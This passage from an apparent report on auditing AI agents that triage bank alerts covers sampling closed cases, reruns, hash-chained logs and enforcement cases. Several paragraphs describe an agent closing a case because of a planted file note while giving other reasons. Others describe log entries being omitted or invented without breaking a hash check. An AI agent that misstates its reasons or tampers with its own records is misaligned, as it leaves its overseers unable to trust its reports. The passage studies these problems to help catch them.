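A bank can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own agent's reasons are wrong. The questions had four fixed answers, the researchers planted the hints, and the result depends on how they judge an admission. When Young applied three methods of judging to the same cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Still, something similar could happen with an alert if the file contains an old note that reads "known customer, no concerns". The agent might close the case because of the note and write only about the festival.

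An agent can cite real records and still have based its decision on something else. The alert-triage system that Torres and colleagues built scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations and 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its claims, but only 0.76 for whether its decision and reasons changed sensibly when a fact was altered.

A bank can run a similar check on important closures. It removes the festival from a copy of the restaurant's file and runs the agent on that copy several times. If the agent still closes the alert as often as before, the festival was probably not decisive, even if the agent gave it as a reason in its note. The bank should treat the stated reasons as claims to verify and rely on the logged lookups to establish what the agent did.

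### Running the agent again

An agent's answers can vary between runs, so a rerun may not reproduce its original decision. At a temperature of zero, a language model should always choose the most likely next word, but its output can still vary. A hosted model processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. This can cause tiny rounding differences that change which word the model chooses, and therefore the text that follows. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying batch size as the main cause. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites the lab's test, in which a large model gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs.

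Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on financial tasks. At a temperature of zero, two small models gave the same text every time, but GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, was consistent only 12.5% of the time. Each condition had only 16 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%.

When an AI model handles the same case repeatedly, its decisions vary less than the steps it takes to reach them. In July 2026 Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 synthetic cases, half of them transaction alerts. On average, 94 to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52% followed the most common sequence of lookups with the same inputs and results. Some of these differences were harmless, such as a request for human help worded differently.

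Before relying on a consistency figure, a bank should check how many times each case ran. Khatchadourian points out that an agent that gives its usual answer nine times out of ten, and otherwise always gives the same other answer, will agree with itself across three runs 73% of the time:

0.9³ + 0.1³ ≈ 0.73

Across eight runs, the figure falls to 43%, although the agent has not changed.

If the bank reruns a case months later, the vendor may have retired the model, and the restaurant's records will have changed. The bank can avoid the problem of changed records by giving the agent the stored results of its original lookups, but it needs a rule for what happens if the agent requests a lookup that wasn't in the original run. Some setups can reproduce a model's output exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports this for a model on a local computer, handling one request at a time with a fixed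 random seed. Hosted services can also be made reproducible, but this makes them somewhat slower.

Even an exact rerun would show only that the agent makes the same decision again. In Khatchadourian's tests, a small model had to compare two sets of accounts under a rule that required escalation for any difference of $10 or more. When the difference was $20, it chose "investigate" instead of "escalate" all three times. A rerun of the restaurant's case that ends in escalation would not prove the original log false either. The bank should therefore keep a full record at the time of the decision rather than rely on recreating it later.

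### Protecting the log from changes

Someone who wants to hide a wrongful closure could edit the log. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one character of the text gives a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

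Suppose someone changes the account number in the restaurant's record from 4471 to 4417. That entry's hash no longer matches its contents. If the person recalculates it, the next entry's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, altered logs of this kind in 2,000 random trials, and the check caught every change. It added tens of microseconds per entry. At 50 microseconds per entry, it would add less than two minutes of computing time a month if the invented bank logged 20 entries for each of its 100,000 monthly closures.

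However, a person who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recalculate every hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that people must still trust the operator if the operator keeps the log. The bank can solve this by giving the latest hash to an outside party every day. If anyone later rewrites the log, its hashes will not match the one the outside party holds.

Protecting a log from later changes doesn't help if an entry was false or missing from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on coding agents. They added a hash chain to the software that runs one agent and writes its log, then made the software leave a model reply out of the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 logs still passed the hash chain's check as intact. The researchers also examined 16 widely available agent frameworks and found none that keeps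 a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal changes when Dai and colleagues altered one part of a log. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. Another model flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones.

A second, separately written record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the agent's software and the model, and compared this record with the agent's own log in both directions. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. It also revealed an unplanned fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, whose logs left out some of the model's requests in 19 of 28 runs.

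A bank already has systems that could supply a second record. Its databases can log each query they receive, and its monitoring system counts the alerts it creates. If the monitoring system created 105,000 alerts, the agent escalated 5,000, and the log contains only 99,600 closures, 400 alerts are missing. The bank should make this comparison before it draws the sample, because a sample drawn from the log could not include the missing alerts.

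An agent's log should be checked against a second record from a system that the agent's team does not control. Khatchadourian deleted lookups from 48 logs and caught every deletion by comparing the logs with a second record. A check that looked only for required lookups caught half. Khatchadourian warns, however, that both records came from the same program, so the comparison could miss a fault that affected both.

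### Privacy and secrecy

Every field that helps a reviewer also stores more information about someone. The restaurant's record contains its takings, and a fuller investigation might add the names of suppliers and relatives who never dealt with the bank. The EU's GDPR requires firms to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it.

A bank could store only a hash of each document and leave the document in its original system. This exposes less data, but if that system later overwrites the document, the bank can use the hash to prove that it changed but not to recover what the agent saw. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that stores the full content in encrypted form, then erases it after a set period and keeps the hashes and decisions. After the erasure, the bank could still show that a review took place but could not re-examine the case, so it should not erase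 the content while it might still be needed for a lookback.

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) need stricter protection. US law forbids a bank to disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists, with exceptions such as disclosure to regulators and law enforcement. An agent's log can easily contain such information, for example if the agent looks up a customer's earlier SARs before deciding on a new alert. Records showing that no SAR exists are sensitive too, because if a bank shared them freely, its refusal to share a customer's records would suggest that it had filed a SAR.

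This limits who can hold the second record. A bank can give an outside party a daily hash, which contains no readable customer data, but it should not share full logs just to make them harder to alter. The bank can keep SAR history in a separate store that only authorised reviewers can open, and put a reference to it in the main log. Engineers tracing the swapped digits could then search the agent's lookups without learning which customers the bank had reported.

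## What routine reviews outside banking have found

Banks do not publish how often they wrongly close alerts. US benefit programmes publish a similar figure for the people they turn away, because federal rules require states to re-examine a random sample of denials. Medical laboratories, insurers and lawyers also re-check closed cases, some far more carefully than others.

### Denied food assistance

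The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes in the United States buy food. States decide who qualifies. Each state reviews two samples, one of households that received benefits and one of negative cases, which are decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits.

*§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a state with 5,000 or more negative cases a month to review at least 800 a year. The state may review 680 if it agrees not to dispute the resulting error rate on the basis of sample size. The smallest states review 150. The recommended method is to pick a random starting point in the list of cases and then take cases at a fixed interval, such as every 50th. Staff may not swap a selected file for another.

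The reviewer looks in the household's record for documents that support the reason the state gave for its decision, and may contact the household if the record does not settle the matter. Under eCFR's *§ 275.13 Review of negative cases*, the decision is invalid if the reviewer still cannot confirm that specific reason. If a state denies a household for missing an interview that the household attended, the denial is therefore an error, even if the household earned too much to qualify. The reviewer reports the case to the state agency, which may have to restore lost benefits.

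Federal staff then reread some of the state's reviews, 160 a year for a large state and 75 for the smallest. eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring* also lets a state that disagrees with a federal finding take the case to an arbitrator who was not directly involved in the check. A bank could likewise have its independent testers reread part of the quality assurance sample, including closures that the first reviewer passed.

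In fiscal year 2025, reviewers found errors in 38.34% of negative cases nationally. State rates ranged from 6.19% in South Dakota to 75.23% in Georgia, according to the *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), posted by North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS). Over the following six months, the state-reported national rate was 36.38%, down from 40.22% in the same months a year earlier. The official rate for fiscal year 2024 was 43.81%, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

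These rates overstate how often states wrongly turn people away, because they also count late letters and faulty procedures. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that a case with an unclear notice counts as an error even if the denial was correct. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* lists the errors behind the overall rate of 44.5% for fiscal year 2023. The decision was inaccurate in 17% of cases, the notice was inaccurate in 18% and hard to understand in 15%, and the state acted late in 13%.

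A bank that counted wrong dispositions and badly written notes in a single error rate would have the same problem, and its managers could halve the reported rate by improving the notes. Even so, 17% is about 85 times the invented bank's closure error rate of 0.2%. The 17% mostly reflects decisions by people, because the federal government has long read the law as barring software from making the final decision on a SNAP case.

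### A penalty on the other kind of error

The regulation in the eCFR still calls for corrective action when errors reach 1% of negative cases. That threshold stopped distinguishing between states after 2012, when the government widened its definition of an error and every state exceeded 1%. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *New Threshold for State Submittal of CAPER Corrective Action Plans* (2016) therefore limited the requirement to states with error rates above the national average, starting in fiscal year 2017. The agency's *SNAP State Requirements for CAPs Related to Official QC Error Rates* (2023) kept that test.

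A threshold set relative to the national rate is easier to meet when states do worse overall. That rate rose from 29% in 2017 to 44.5% in 2023, so a state with a steady rate of 40% would have needed a plan in 2017 but not in 2023.

Errors in the benefits states pay out cost them much more than wrongful denials do. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) explains that from fiscal year 2028, states must pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. That rate counts overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits, so it excludes households the state wrongly denied.

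In Georgia, this has directed attention to payment errors. The state's payment error rate was 15.21% in 2025, and the Georgia Department of Human Services' *Georgia's Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Error Rate Corrective Action Plan* (2026) estimates that a rate above 10% would cost the state $540 million. The plan includes new software checks, second reviews of risky cases before approval, and an AI-supported tool that looks for households whose expenses exceed their income. It does not mention the error rate for denials, which rose to 82.81% in the six months to March 2026, but the legislature had asked only about payment errors. Georgia still owes the federal government a plan for its denials, though no comparable sum of money depends on it.

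Some of Georgia's measures could add wrongful denials. Households that report no income will have to renew every three months, and each renewal is another chance for a lost form to end their benefits. The state has also asked to let software make final decisions, which it expects to reduce human error. The denial sample would be the obvious way to check whether it does.

Reviewers can also learn little about local faults from a statewide sample. North Carolina reviewed 704 negative cases in fiscal year 2025 and found 270 invalid, or 38.35%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. NCDHHS's *Cumulative FNS Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks the cases down by county. Wake County had 54, enough for a margin of about 12 points, but Wilkes County had only two, one of which was invalid. A bank that divides 500 reviews among dozens of products will have the same problem.

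The sample also leaves out households whose benefits stopped because their approval period ran out, so it may miss a family that never received its renewal letter. Like an alert that a rule suppressed, that family's case ended without a decision that anyone could sample.

### Denied unemployment claims

States also check the unemployment claims they deny, through a programme called Denied Claims Accuracy. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part B* describes how states list three kinds of denial separately and draw a random sample from each list every week. Monetary denials go to people who earned too little to qualify. Separation denials concern why someone left a job, and nonseparation denials cover everything else, such as not looking for work. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the sample at 150 denials of each kind per state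 per year. State investigators who are independent of the original decision audit the sampled denials.

These investigators go further than SNAP's reviewers usually do. They interview people again and collect new evidence, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. Over ten years, they found that 9% to 19% of denials were improper. Nationally, 11.26% of monetary denials were improper in 2023. In a single state, a rate of 11% from 150 cases has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

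Gathering the facts again matters most when the original data were wrong. In Georgia, 34.81% of monetary denials were improper, and incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors. A reviewer who read only the state's file might have concluded that the agency applied the rules correctly to the wages on record.

The programme also counts wrong decisions separately from correct decisions in which the agency made an error. In California, 97.45% of monetary denials contained an error, but only 25.58% were improper. Most of the other errors occurred because the agency did not handle a worker's more recent wages as the law requires, though those wages would not have changed the result.

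The investigators' results for California also show how unevenly errors can be spread. Sometimes the agency had recalculated a worker's entitlement before the audit. The figures in the last column here come from multiplying O'Rourke's figures.

| What the agency had done | Files audited | Denials they represent | Share improper | Improper denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalculation | 95 | 113,543 | 1.72% | 1,950 |
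| Recalculated on the usual period's wages | 27 | 29,873 | 90.40% | 27,010 |
| Recalculated on another period's wages | 12 | 13,946 | 81.01% | 11,300 |

About 95% of the improper denials were in the two groups the agency had recalculated, which made up 28% of the total. O'Rourke suggests that these were harder cases with unclear wage records. Another likely reason is that the agency recalculated because the first decision was wrong, in which case it may already have paid some of these people. The Labor Department publishes an adjusted rate that excludes denials the agency corrected or a judge reversed before the audit finished.

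The equivalent in banking would be a closed alert that someone later reopened. Banks should count such an alert as a wrongful closure when they measure the agent's performance, but leave it out when they measure how much suspicious activity remains unreported.

A state that runs the audits badly, for example by finishing them late, must explain in its annual quality plan how it will fix the problem. O'Rourke recommends using the results to find faults in each state's process. A bank would also get the most value from its own review results by using them this way.

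### Medicaid's missing denials

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, mostly checks payments. Contractors reviewed about 48,000 claims and managed care payments to calculate the 2025 error rate, according to KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program*. Payment reviews miss people who were wrongly refused coverage, because they have no paid claims to sample.

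A smaller programme, Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control, covers those people. Once every three years, each state must review at least 200 Medicaid denials and terminations and another 200 from the related children's programme, using staff separate from those who made the decisions. States correct the errors and send the federal government a plan. West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *March 2025 Report* (2025) records 67 such reviews completed that month and 420 in the year so far. There does not appear to be a published national error rate for these denials, as there is for SNAP.

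In 2023 the federal government discovered a software fault that affected far more people than these samples cover. States must try to renew each person's coverage automatically from data they already hold. In about 30 states, the software checked eligibility by household rather than by person, so children who still qualified could lose coverage because of a question about a parent. The government told every state to check its system, and nearly 500,000 people got their coverage back. A reviewer could have found the fault in one file, but only by testing each family member's eligibility separately, as the law required.

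### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and sent people a questionnaire when the two did not match. If someone did not reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. The system also spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks, which could make it look as if the worker had been paid while claiming benefits.

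The agency demanded the money back, plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and took wages and tax refunds to collect it. It stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and their lawyers challenged them in hearings and in a federal lawsuit. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 automatic findings, it reversed 93% of them. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024.

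Routine sampling could have exposed this almost immediately. If 93% of findings were wrong, the chance that five randomly chosen ones were all correct was

0.07^5 ≈ 0.0000017

or about one in 600,000. The sample would have had to include fraud findings as a group of their own, because 150 nonseparation denials a year cover many other issues. Reviewers would also have had to contact the claimants. Someone who read only the file would have seen a mismatch in earnings and an unanswered questionnaire, and might well have agreed with the software.

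### Australia's cancelled payments

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or do not apply for enough jobs. Repeated failures can end their payments. In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over some of these cancellations, so they had to consider a person's circumstances first. The automated process kept cancelling payments without that step until July 2024. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported that the process had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments in this way.

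That is about 36 cancellations a month, few enough for one official to read them all. But an official using the old rules would have passed every file, because each person had missed the requirements and the software had done what its designers intended. Legal scrutiny inside and outside government, rather than a routine sample, seems to have exposed the fault.

The error rate was effectively 100%, so sample size calculations are irrelevant. A bank could make the same mistake if its reviewers worked from the agent's instructions and nobody compared those instructions with the law. Whenever a rule changes, someone should rework one closed case directly from the new rule.

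### Cervical smears

Medicine has required people to re-examine negative results for much longer. A cytotechnologist examines a cervical smear, a slide of cells from the cervix, under a microscope for signs of cancer. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that overworked laboratories were missing cancers, and Congress tightened the law the following year.

The rules that followed require US laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the smears that their cytotechnologists call negative. A supervisor or another qualified person does this before the laboratory reports the results. The sample must include slides chosen at random and slides from women at higher risk. When a woman has a seriously abnormal smear, the laboratory must also reread her negative slides from the previous five years and issue a corrected report if an old mistake affects her current care.

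Rescreening 10% of negative smears is a weak check on an individual's work. Suppose a cytotechnologist calls 5,000 smears negative in a year, and 25 of them are abnormal. A random 10% will contain two or three of the 25 on average. If the second reader recognises 70% of those, the laboratory will catch about two. For a colleague who misses twice as many, it will catch three or four. A difference that small could easily be hidden by chance in a year's results, and in both cases most of the errors are among the 90% of smears that nobody rescreens.

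The second reader also knows that someone has already called every slide negative and that almost all of them are. People tend to miss rare targets in these conditions. The 10% mixes random slides with high-risk ones, so a laboratory that pools the two groups cannot extrapolate the result to the rest.

Rereading a patient's old slides after a bad result has the opposite bias. The reader knows that disease was found later, and may see warning signs in slides that a careful person could reasonably have judged normal at the time.

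Machines took over part of this work in the 1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a slide scanner called AutoPap in 1995 to choose negative smears for rescreening. In 1998 it approved a version that could also clear slides by itself. This version scored every slide for signs of abnormality, and the laboratory could file the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, without anyone reading them. People read all the others. The 10% sample was replaced by a second reading of the highest-scoring slides, at least 15% of the slides, if the first reader had called them negative. A person always read slides from high-risk women.

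This arrangement resembles using an agent to close low-scoring alerts. A bank could copy its sensible limits by capping the share of alerts that software may close and excluding some customers altogether. But as with any sample chosen by score, the second readings cannot reveal an abnormal slide that the machine scored low.

### Normal chest X-rays

Newer systems do the same with chest X-rays. In 2022 ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report, without a radiologist, on X-rays it classifies as normal. It passes all the others to a person.

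Plesner and colleagues tested the system on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and published the results in *Radiology* in 2023. Specialist chest radiologists reread every image to establish the right answer, so the study did not score the software against the original reports. They judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal.

The software would have cleared 130 X-rays, ten of which were abnormal, including one that was critical. In this report's terms, its recall was 99.1%, meaning that it would have passed that share of the abnormal X-rays to a person. The original radiologists' reports had identified only 72.3% of them as abnormal. The software's closure error rate was 7.7% (10 ÷ 130), which was high despite the high recall because most of these patients had something wrong with them, whereas most cases in a bank do not. The software would also have saved little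 work, since the 130 made up less than 9% of all the X-rays.

A second study by Plesner's group, in 2024, tested a different commercial system on X-rays from 1,961 patients. When set to catch at least 98% of abnormal X-rays, the software could clear about half of the normal ones. When the researchers set it to miss as many abnormal X-rays as radiologists' reports did, the software missed 27 critical findings and the reports missed 14. Two systems that miss the same share of abnormal cases can therefore do different amounts of harm. A bank that replaces analysts with an agent should compare what each one misses as well as how often, since 20 missed cash deposits may matter less than one missed terrorist payment.

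Both studies used old images, so they do not show how often a hospital would catch the software's mistakes in daily use. A patient with a missed tumour will usually come back with symptoms, but perhaps too late.

### Denied insurance claims

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Coding specialists and doctors re-examined a random sample of 250 denied requests for advance approval and 250 denied requests for payment.

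The reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests for approval met Medicare's coverage rules, as did 18% of the refused payments. Some insurers had added their own clinical criteria. Others had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. Many of the wrongful payment refusals came from mistakes in manual review or in the insurers' claims software.

An earlier review by the same office found that patients and doctors appealed about 1% of denials between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers reversed 75% of those they reconsidered. That 75% is far too high to use as an error rate for all denials, because people appeal when they have a strong case. Because there were so few appeals, most wrongful denials were left in place. The random sample gives a much better estimate of the overall error rate, though the two reviews cover different years.

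Plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth claim that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short nursing home care, and that more than 90% of the denials people appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to continue. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it covers only the few patients who appealed, so nobody can tell from it how often the algorithm was wrong.

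A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show which denials were wrong.

Regulators have mostly responded by requiring a person to decide. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow Medicare's coverage rules and get a suitable health professional to review any denial on medical grounds. Federal guidance lets them use algorithms if they also consider each patient's circumstances. A California law in force since 2025 allows only licensed professionals to make such denials.

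A signature may add little scrutiny, however. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process only matched simple claims to diagnosis codes. None of these rules requires an insurer to let outsiders recheck a random sample of AI-assisted denials and publish the result, as the inspector general did for a single week in 2019.

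### Discarded documents in lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of emails to search, so lawyers often use software that ranks documents by likely relevance and leave the lowest-ranked ones unread. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of these unread documents to estimate the share that are relevant. This share is equivalent to the closure error rate for cases closed by AI.

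One well-known protocol comes from a case about price-fixing in the US chicken industry. In January 2018 the federal court in Chicago ordered each company that used software to search its documents to check the results with three random samples. The samples were 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that reviewers had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the search had excluded from human review. An expert on the case then judged all 3,000 mixed together, without knowing which sample a document came from or how it had been classified.

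The table uses invented results for a company with a million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 60,000 | 500 | 475 | 57,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 40,000 | 500 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Nobody read | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

The elusion rate is 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%. Recall, by the same calculation as for a bank's closures, is

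57,000 ÷ (57,000 + 2,000 + 9,000) ≈ 84%

Based on the 2,000 unread documents, the true elusion rate could be between about 0.6% and 1.5%, which would put recall between 88% and 78%. The court said in its order that a recall estimate of around 70 to 80% was consistent with an adequate search but not enough to prove one. It also told the lawyers to consider whether the missed documents were important or just repeated what they already had.

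This is the closest thing to a ready-made design for banks. It makes the review blind by mixing closed and escalated cases, and it tests the people as well as the software. In a bank, the middle group would be alerts that an agent escalated and an analyst then closed. A bank that samples only the agent's closures would miss errors in that group.

The recall figure does not carry over to banks. Courts accept an incomplete search because reading everything would cost too much for the value of the case, but the duty to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) has no such allowance. The companies also had to show their results, including relevant documents that the test had uncovered, to opponents who had good reason to look for weaknesses. A bank's sample gets that kind of scrutiny only if an examiner provides it.

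### Where nobody can appeal

The sample sizes in these programmes suit common errors, so a bank that used one would learn much less from it than a public agency does. If a SNAP reviewer reads 680 denials and 17% are wrong, the sample contains about 116 wrong decisions. A sample of 680 of the invented bank's closures would contain one or two wrongful ones on average, and 26% of such samples would contain none.

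Appeals also make a weak sampling programme safer than it looks. Michigan's claimants knew without an audit that the state was taking their wages. If MiDAS had been wrongly dismissing fraud cases, nobody would have gone to court, and the agency might still be using it. Nobody appeals a dismissed alert either, so reviewers have to use the sample to find faults that the people affected would reveal in other fields.

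Customers object when a bank freezes an account or rejects a claim, as they did over Bank of America's handling of benefit cards. Managers who judge an AI agent by complaints will therefore see only the harm from it acting too often, and will be tempted to let it close more cases. They could counter this by reporting complaints each month alongside the estimated number of wrongful closures and its upper bound, even when reviewers found none.

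## What enforcement records show about banks

Banks do not publish how many suspicious cases their software dismisses, but regulators publish orders against banks whose monitoring has failed. The most detailed orders describe how the software worked, what the bank's own tests had found and what managers did about it. Most of the systems followed fixed rules, and none of the cases below depended on a decision by an AI agent.

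### Capped alerts at U.S. Bank

Between 2009 and 2014, U.S. Bank, one of the country's largest retail banks, capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could produce. It based the caps on how many people it had to investigate alerts rather than on how risky the activity was. If the software found 900 customers suspicious in a month and the cap was 500, investigators would receive the 500 with the highest scores, and the other 400 would never become alerts.

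The OCC warned the bank several times that caps based on staffing could lead to enforcement action. Prosecutors who later charged the bank said it deliberately hid the practice from the OCC.

The bank knew the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity, because its staff investigated samples of the activity just below them. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the previous year, between 30% and 80% of the activity they tested had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). Another published figure for November 2011 is about half. The most likely explanation for the difference seems to be that the range covers a year of tests and the second figure covers a single round.

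At a yield of 30%, the lowest in that range, a random sample of ten files would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one suspicious file (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97), so even a sample that small would very likely have exposed the problem. Managers stopped the testing and kept the caps.

The bank removed the caps in 2014 and reviewed the previous six months. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 SARs, or about one report for every 11 alerts. That yield was lower than the 30% to 80% found in the tests, probably because the review reached far below the caps, while the tests had looked just below them. If the bank had applied the test rates to everything below its caps, it would have greatly overestimated what it was missing.

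In February 2018 U.S. Bank agreed to pay prosecutors and regulators a total of $613 million. Two years later FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000. Two subordinates had warned him in memos that the anti-money-laundering staff were "stretched dangerously thin".

### A filter that denied fraud claims

During the pandemic, several US states paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards issued by Bank of America. If a cardholder reported that money had been stolen, federal law required the bank to investigate. In autumn 2020 the bank replaced proper investigations with an automated filter built on a simple set of flags. When a claim triggered the filter, the bank denied it and froze the account. The bank also applied the filter to some claims it had already investigated and paid.

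Bank of America improperly froze the accounts of thousands of people in 2020 and 2021, according to Reuters' *Bank of America Fined $225 Million for 'Botched' Disbursement of Jobless Benefits*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law, fined the bank $100 million in July 2022 (OCC, 2022), and the OCC fined it $125 million. Both agencies ordered the bank to compensate customers.

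The flags may have been reasonable grounds for looking more closely at a claim, but the bank wrongly treated them as the result of the investigation. It could have used them to choose which claims a person should read first.

The bank received the penalties less than two years after it adopted the filter. Prosecutors charged U.S. Bank nine years after it began capping its alerts. Unemployed people who could not buy food complained loudly, while the caps upset nobody outside U.S. Bank.

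### A very high percentage of alerts

Community Federal Savings Bank, a small bank in Woodhaven, New York, used an automated triage system that, in the OCC's words, "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". In May 2026, the OCC announced a consent order against the bank for breaching duties that included running a compliance programme and reporting suspicious activity (OCC, 2026). The announcement mentions no fine.

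A high closure rate is not a fault by itself. The invented bank's agent closes 95% of its alerts, and 99.8% of those closures are right. If nine in ten alerts are false positives, a triage system that closed only half of them would waste investigators' time. Community Federal would have had to reread a sample of closed alerts to learn its closure error rate, which would show whether its system closed too many.

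The bank's payment processing had also grown significantly since 2020 and included cross-border business, according to Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026). A rule for closing cases that suited a local savings bank's customers might work badly on international payments. The bank could have checked for this by sampling closed cases from the new business separately.

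The phrase "auto-closed" could describe a fixed rule or an AI model equally well, so the case is weak evidence about either. It is still the closest of these cases to a setup where software closes alerts and people check a sample, because the system dismissed individual alerts that had already been raised.

### The 20-point threshold at Merrill Lynch and Bank of America

Bank of America built its own monitoring system, Event Processor, and used it for its brokerage arm Merrill Lynch as well. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law firm's account of the bank's settlement with FinCEN, explains how the system decided which customers to investigate:

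1. A rule raised an alert, and the system gave it a number of points.
2. The system grouped the alerts by customer instead of sending each one to an investigator.
3. If a customer's group reached 20 points within 13 months, the system opened a case.
4. If the group stayed below 20, in general nobody investigated.

If the restaurant's cash deposits had raised four alerts in a year, each worth four points, the restaurant would have scored 16 and no one would have read any of the alerts.

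The bank's managers had agreed on the 20-point threshold by "stakeholder judgment", without first testing how much it would miss, and the bank kept it until December 2023. The system also assigned only one point to some factors that the bank's own tests had shown to be high-risk. If the points simply added up, a customer could trigger such a factor 19 times in 13 months without anyone opening a case.

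The US securities regulator, the SEC, acted against Merrill first, fining it $7.5 million in June 2026 over its use of the system between April 2020 and September 2024. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that Merrill investigated only groups that scored 20 or more, although its own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that investigating some lower-scoring groups would have led to SARs. *SEC fines BofA's Merrill Lynch $7.5M over AML lapses* (Place, 2026) puts the unreported activity at hundreds of millions of dollars.

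Merrill had delegated most of this work to its parent company, but the SEC still held Merrill responsible for the reports it failed to file. A bank that buys an AI agent from a vendor should expect the same treatment.

### What Bank of America's tests had shown

On 13 October 2026, FinCEN, the OCC and OFAC (the Treasury office that enforces sanctions) announced penalties against Bank of America. The bank admitted the facts and violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), so they are firmer evidence than a regulator's untested allegations. It admitted wilfully breaking the law from January 2018 to July 2025.

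When the bank tested groups that had scored just below 20, between 38% and 45% of them led to SARs. At 38%, a random sample of ten such groups would have less than a 1% chance of containing no reportable activity. As at U.S. Bank, the sample was large enough, and the problem was what managers did with the result.

In 2021 the bank recalibrated the system. According to Legal 500, the change lowered the risk weights overall. The bank presented it as a "case load reduction" and described some loss of suspicious activity reports (SARs) as "permissible".

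In 2023 another test showed gaps in the system's controls. The bank's global head of financial crimes at the time told a senior manager to repeat it, and the conclusion of the second test was that the system was "working as intended". A bank can have good reasons to repeat a test, such as incomplete data in the first one. But it should write down what was wrong with the first test before it sees the new result, and report both results.

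For most of this period the bank also lacked an objective false-negative tolerance, a limit set in advance on how much suspicious activity it would accept missing. For example, it could have decided to lower the threshold if more than 5% of the groups scoring 15 to 19 led to SARs. In a random sample of 100 of those groups, a yield of 38% would produce about 38 SARs, clearly above the limit. Without a limit, the managers who wanted fewer cases could decide after each test how much missed activity was acceptable.

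It is surprising that FinCEN would fault a bank for this, because the duty to report makes no allowance for misses. Yet FinCEN seems to expect a bank to decide how many misses are too many, probably because every threshold implies some tolerance and a bank that never states one still misses cases. A bank that met its own tolerance would still have to file any report it owed.

### How much the bank missed

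Three sets of figures describe the misses, and they measure different things.

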